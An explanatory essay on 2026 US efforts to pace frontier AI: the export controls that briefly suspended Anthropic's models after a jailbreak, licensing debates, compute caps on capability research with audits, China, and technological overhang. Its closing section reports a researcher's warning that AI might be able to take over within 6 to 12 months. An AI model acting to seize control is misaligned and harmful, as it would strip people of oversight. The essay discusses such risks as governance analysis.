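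Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including those the rule did not cover.

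In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was shaky. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations are a strained fit for access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. A rule that would have put model weights on the control list might have helped, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

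The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. MeriTalk reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks and cooperate more with the government. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

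The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that these events turned a voluntary scheme into compulsory approval. OpenAI may have wanted to cooperate anyway, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Whether development slowed

The controls delayed use of the models. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had a limited release for at least 12. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval, estimates that AI models often last 10 to 15 months. On that basis, Fable 5 lost about 4 to 6 per cent of its useful life and GPT-5.6 about 3 to 4 per cent.

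There is much less reason to think they slowed development. Neither company had to stop training models, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The main direct effect on research would have come from the ban on use by Anthropic's foreign employees. If 30 per cent of its researchers were foreign nationals, and the new models made researchers 1.5 times as productive as the older ones did, the ban would have cut the team's output by 10 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.35 times its level with the older models. Over 18 days, the team would have lost less than two days of work.

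Indirect effects are harder to estimate. The controls diverted work as well as delaying it, because Anthropic's engineers had to work on new safeguards. The Cato Institute reports that Fable came back with more limits and handed more requests to weaker models. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but it published that forecast on the day the government lifted the controls on Anthropic. An interruption of less than three weeks is unlikely to have moved much research abroad.

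People inside the industry evidently did not think the government had already paced development. In July, after both releases, employees of frontier companies were still asking the government to support tools for pacing it, and in September Amodei called for slower progress.

Later delays may be harder to see. A company that expects a government review can begin discussions before it announces a launch date and release the model on schedule. The public would see no delay, even if the company could have released the model a month earlier without the review. Training dates would be better evidence than release dates, but companies have little reason to publish them.

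### Objections and replies

Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute complains that nobody outside the process knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers the 2026 system worse in some ways because companies have no published standard to meet and no proper way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court to get information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

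The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* offers a partial defence. Any workable approval system would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Some of the test questions probably have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them. But the government does not need to hide its deadlines or appeals procedure. Secret requirements would keep AI companies from planning, much as changing requirements hurt nuclear builders.

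Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown had more to do with that quarrel than with the jailbreak. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could give early access to political allies or hold back a rival company's model. Such abuse would be easier to detect if the government published its reasons and a court reviewed them.

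Another objection is that licensing helps large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. A rule that covered only frontier models would spare most of them, and the cost of training already keeps them from the frontier. The objection is stronger for companies just below the rule's threshold, which would face a new expense as they caught up. Licensing is easier to enforce when there are only a few developers, but it could help keep their number small.

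According to the same essay, holding back one model could delay benefits across the whole economy, from medical diagnosis to computer security. If approval took as long as it did for drugs in the late 1960s, a typical AI model would be obsolete before anyone could buy it. The delays of June 2026 were much shorter, and customers could use other models in the meantime. The benefit lost to a delay is therefore the new model's advantage over the best available substitute, which may be small for writing emails and large for a new kind of medical research.

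The standard for approval may matter more than the time limit for review. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but argued that applying the June standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. A 30-day review could block a release indefinitely if it required perfect safeguards.

Whether such a ban lasted would depend partly on who noticed it. Many people knew what they had lost with Fable, because Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people. If the government blocks a model before release, the people who would have benefited may never hear of it, like most patients whom an unapproved drug would help.

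Both the Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law, which could require public reasons for decisions and give companies a right of appeal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes adding free-speech protections to any licensing of weights, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. AI Now advises Congress to spell out a regulator's powers because, since 2024, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

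A law would also be harder to undo than executive action. The 1962 drug law is still in force. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirement within hours of returning to office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*), and the export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

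## Whether early rules could slow a rapid rise in AI capability

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, because AI systems that do AI research would help build better systems, which would then do the research faster. Most of the rules in this history worked more slowly than that. About five years passed after the 1962 law before drug approvals slowed to an average of 27 months, and reactor licence reviews kept getting longer for a decade.

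In AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November the group thought that AI was speeding up research earlier than the scenario had supposed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

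METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power to test those ideas, and the extra computing power also speeds up progress. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing power should slow research more than METR's figures would imply.

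### Reviews of a fixed length

Suppose a developer trains a new generation of models every four months. With a one-month review before release, customers get each model a month later, but the developer can start on the next one during the review and still train three generations a year. If the review comes before each training run instead, and the developer can do nothing useful while it waits, each generation takes five months and the rate falls to 2.4 a year.

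A developer that loses a fifth of its generations to review will lose more as AI speeds up research. If development takes D months and review takes R months, the developer trains 12 / (D + R) generations a year.

| Development time | Generations a year with no review | With a one-month review | With a three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 12 | 6 | 3 |
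| 2 weeks | 24 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1 week | 48 | 9.6 | 3.7 |

(The table counts a month as four weeks.) Development becomes 16 times faster between the top row and the bottom one, but the number of generations only quadruples with one-month reviews and roughly doubles with three-month reviews. The review becomes the main limit once it takes longer than development. However fast research gets, one-month reviews allow at most 12 generations a year and three-month reviews at most four.

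In practice, the developer would keep working during a review. A one-month review might not lengthen a four-month cycle at all if the developer can spend that month on data and experiments that the next model needs anyway. This gets harder as development speeds up, because a developer that needs two weeks for a whole generation has at most two weeks of work to do while it waits. The developer could also make fewer, larger jumps, so that more progress passes through each review, but that would make it harder to judge a new model by the behaviour of the last one.

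The "speed limit" that Amodei proposed in November would impose this kind of delay. A developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company could lengthen it over time.

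Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. If there are six more model generations between the start of self-improvement and the point of no return, the waits total 84 days, and only if research stops completely during each one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives smaller figures from the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are probably so short partly because researchers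 could keep working with older models while they waited.

### What a rule made in advance would need

A rule made beforehand could lengthen a takeoff considerably if five things were true:

- the speed of progress depends on inputs that the rule can reach;
- the rule is already in force when progress accelerates;
- developers keep to it as the rewards for breaking it grow;
- the work does not simply move abroad;
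- developers do not quickly recover the lost time.

### Inputs

Private donors could replace federal money for stem cell research, but a developer would have trouble getting around a limit on advanced AI chips because few companies can make them.

Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) argue that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labour, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Postponing one step does little. Lifland's model suggests that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

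Larsen and Dean propose instead that a company use no more than 15 per cent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable. The rest would go mostly to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year.

A simple model helps to show why a cap could have a large effect. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

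software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour and C is the computing power used for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by spending 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research. A 15 per cent cap leaves C at 23 per cent of its old level. If L stays the same, progress falls to 52 per cent of its old speed (0.23^0.45). But AI researchers need computing power too. If they did all the research, L would fall in the same proportion as C, and progress would fall to 23 per cent of its old speed. The same cap would therefore slow research more as AI took over the work.

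The cap limits a share of a company's total computing power, though, so the amount it allows grows as the company buys more chips. If that total doubled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal the original 64 per cent after about two years. Better methods would also get more progress out of each chip. The line between kinds of research is blurry, as Larsen and Dean admit, because some safety work also makes models more capable.

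In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models;
- a requirement to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else;
- a ban on using models for AI research until perhaps nine months after they finish training;
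- a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

They consider the limit on risk the best of these in principle, but it is the hardest to apply. A monthly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99^12), and no test can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a cap slows research immediately, while a rule about older models helps more over the long term. They would ideally combine the two.

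### Having the rule ready

Thalidomide is the best argument for making a rule before anyone needs it. Frances Kelsey could keep the drug off the American market because the 1938 drug law was already in force.

New rules can take a long time to write. The NRC spent more than five years on its new framework for reactors, and a takeoff that began in 2027 could be over before a similar effort produced a draft. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay assumes a cap in January 2027, but no American law required one as of early December 2026. Rushing is also risky, because the people writing an early rule are partly guessing, as Collingridge warned.

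Lifland and colleagues argued in August that the US government could already make companies slow down with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make the rule more effective and cheaper. The export controls on Anthropic in June support both claims, since officials acted quickly but cut off customers the rule did not cover.

Public opinion may not be the main obstacle to slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the problem is that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. Leicht expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

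### Keeping to the rule

Molecular biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium, but one laboratory broke the NIH guidelines during the race to make insulin. A developer close to automating its own research would have far more to gain from breaking the rules than that laboratory did. Outsiders can see a data centre as easily as a reactor, but they cannot tell whether its chips are running a model for customers or training the next one.

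Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips and classify it as capability research or something else. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs such audited records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was monitoring.

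In the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think more auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15 per cent cap might actually be using 21 per cent. By Greenblatt's equation, its progress would then be about 16 per cent faster than the rule was meant to allow, or 40 per cent faster if AI did all the research. Cheating on that scale would weaken the cap but leave much of its effect.

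### Developers in China

Clusters of inventors seldom re-form in another country after a rule breaks them up, which suggests that American AI research would not simply move abroad. But China already has capable AI developers, so encryption is the more worrying precedent. Foreign companies built businesses on encryption products that American companies could not export.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its AI computing power is about nine times China's. Suppose America has nine units and China has one. If American developers devote 15 per cent of their computing power to capability research and Chinese developers devote 64 per cent, America uses 1.35 units and China uses 0.64, so America still does about twice as much. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power when American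 companies could not. Four equal American companies would each have only 0.34 units for capability research, about half of what a pooled Chinese project would have. The margin would also shrink if American export controls failed and China could buy more chips.

Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to train on and less valuable secrets to steal. This would help most while China was behind. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so a national rule would eventually need an agreement with China.

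### Whether a paused field catches up

If chips kept improving during a five-year ban on AI research, developers could use the better chips as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities could jump back towards their old trend. Society would then have less time to get used to each step than if there had been no ban. The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If chip performance at a given price doubles every two years, a developer gets 5.7 times as much for its money after five years, but only 9 per cent more after three months.

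AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for past cases of this pattern in several hundred graphs. The graphs come from 21 earlier case studies of technological progress and from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on costs and production. The author looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. To count as overhang, the pause had to come from outside the technology, as with a war or a ban, and the catch-up had to come from better inputs.

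No graph fully matched, but the land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other things. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but never quite reached the old trend before progress stopped again.

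The capacity of optical cables returned to its trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, since moving to the next generation of cable took three simultaneous changes when most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts as physicists replaced designs that had reached their limits. American Prohibition was a more promising case, since the government banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933 while industry elsewhere kept improving. But no usable data on production costs was found, and people drank less after Prohibition than before it.

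AI Impacts offers three possible reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary restrictions tend to become permanent or to leave stricter rules behind. A ban also drives away investors quickly and skilled people more slowly. And an input may improve more slowly when one of its main customers has to stop buying it.

The search is a good reason not to assume that a paused field will catch up, but the evidence is limited. Many of the several hundred graphs had no clear trend, and few showed a pause that came from outside the field, so only a handful of cases are relevant.

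AI could also differ from earlier technologies, depending on the rule. A complete ban would reduce demand for AI chips, because AI is one of their largest markets. Larsen and Dean's cap would move chips from research to customers, so companies would still have reason to buy them and investors would have reason to stay. If the government then lifted the cap, a company could move the chips back almost at once. Raising research's share of the company's computing power from 15 to 64 per cent would give its researchers more than four times as much, plus a share of any chips bought in the meantime. Relaxing the cap in steps would reduce the risk of such a sudden increase.

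### Whether to slow down at all

In 2022, Grace argued only that slowing AI deserved serious study. Some researchers now go much further. Lifland wants companies to pause capability research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, and to resume slowly if China refuses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November, warning that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.

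Amodei wants slower progress but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety research needs. A 90-day waiting period is valuable if a few extra months would let that research catch up, but if the research needs many years, the rule achieves little unless it leads to a stronger one.

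Extra safety research does not always require a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, extra safety research delays new capabilities only if its computing power comes from capability research rather than from customers. In Gan's main example, early safety research using computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was smaller to begin with. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The result depends on how well computing power turns into useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured for systems more capable than today's.

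In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI's capabilities will determine how fast society changes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt to it much more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object to making the status quo a goal in itself, and put more weight on reforming institutions and making society resilient. They also question whether AI is close to automating its own research. In their group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced on open-ended research questions.

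If existing rules about medicine, law and other professions already slow many of AI's effects, a cap on capability research would add less than its supporters hope. But those rules do little about dangers that arise before anyone adopts a model. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can use them without approval from a hospital or bank.
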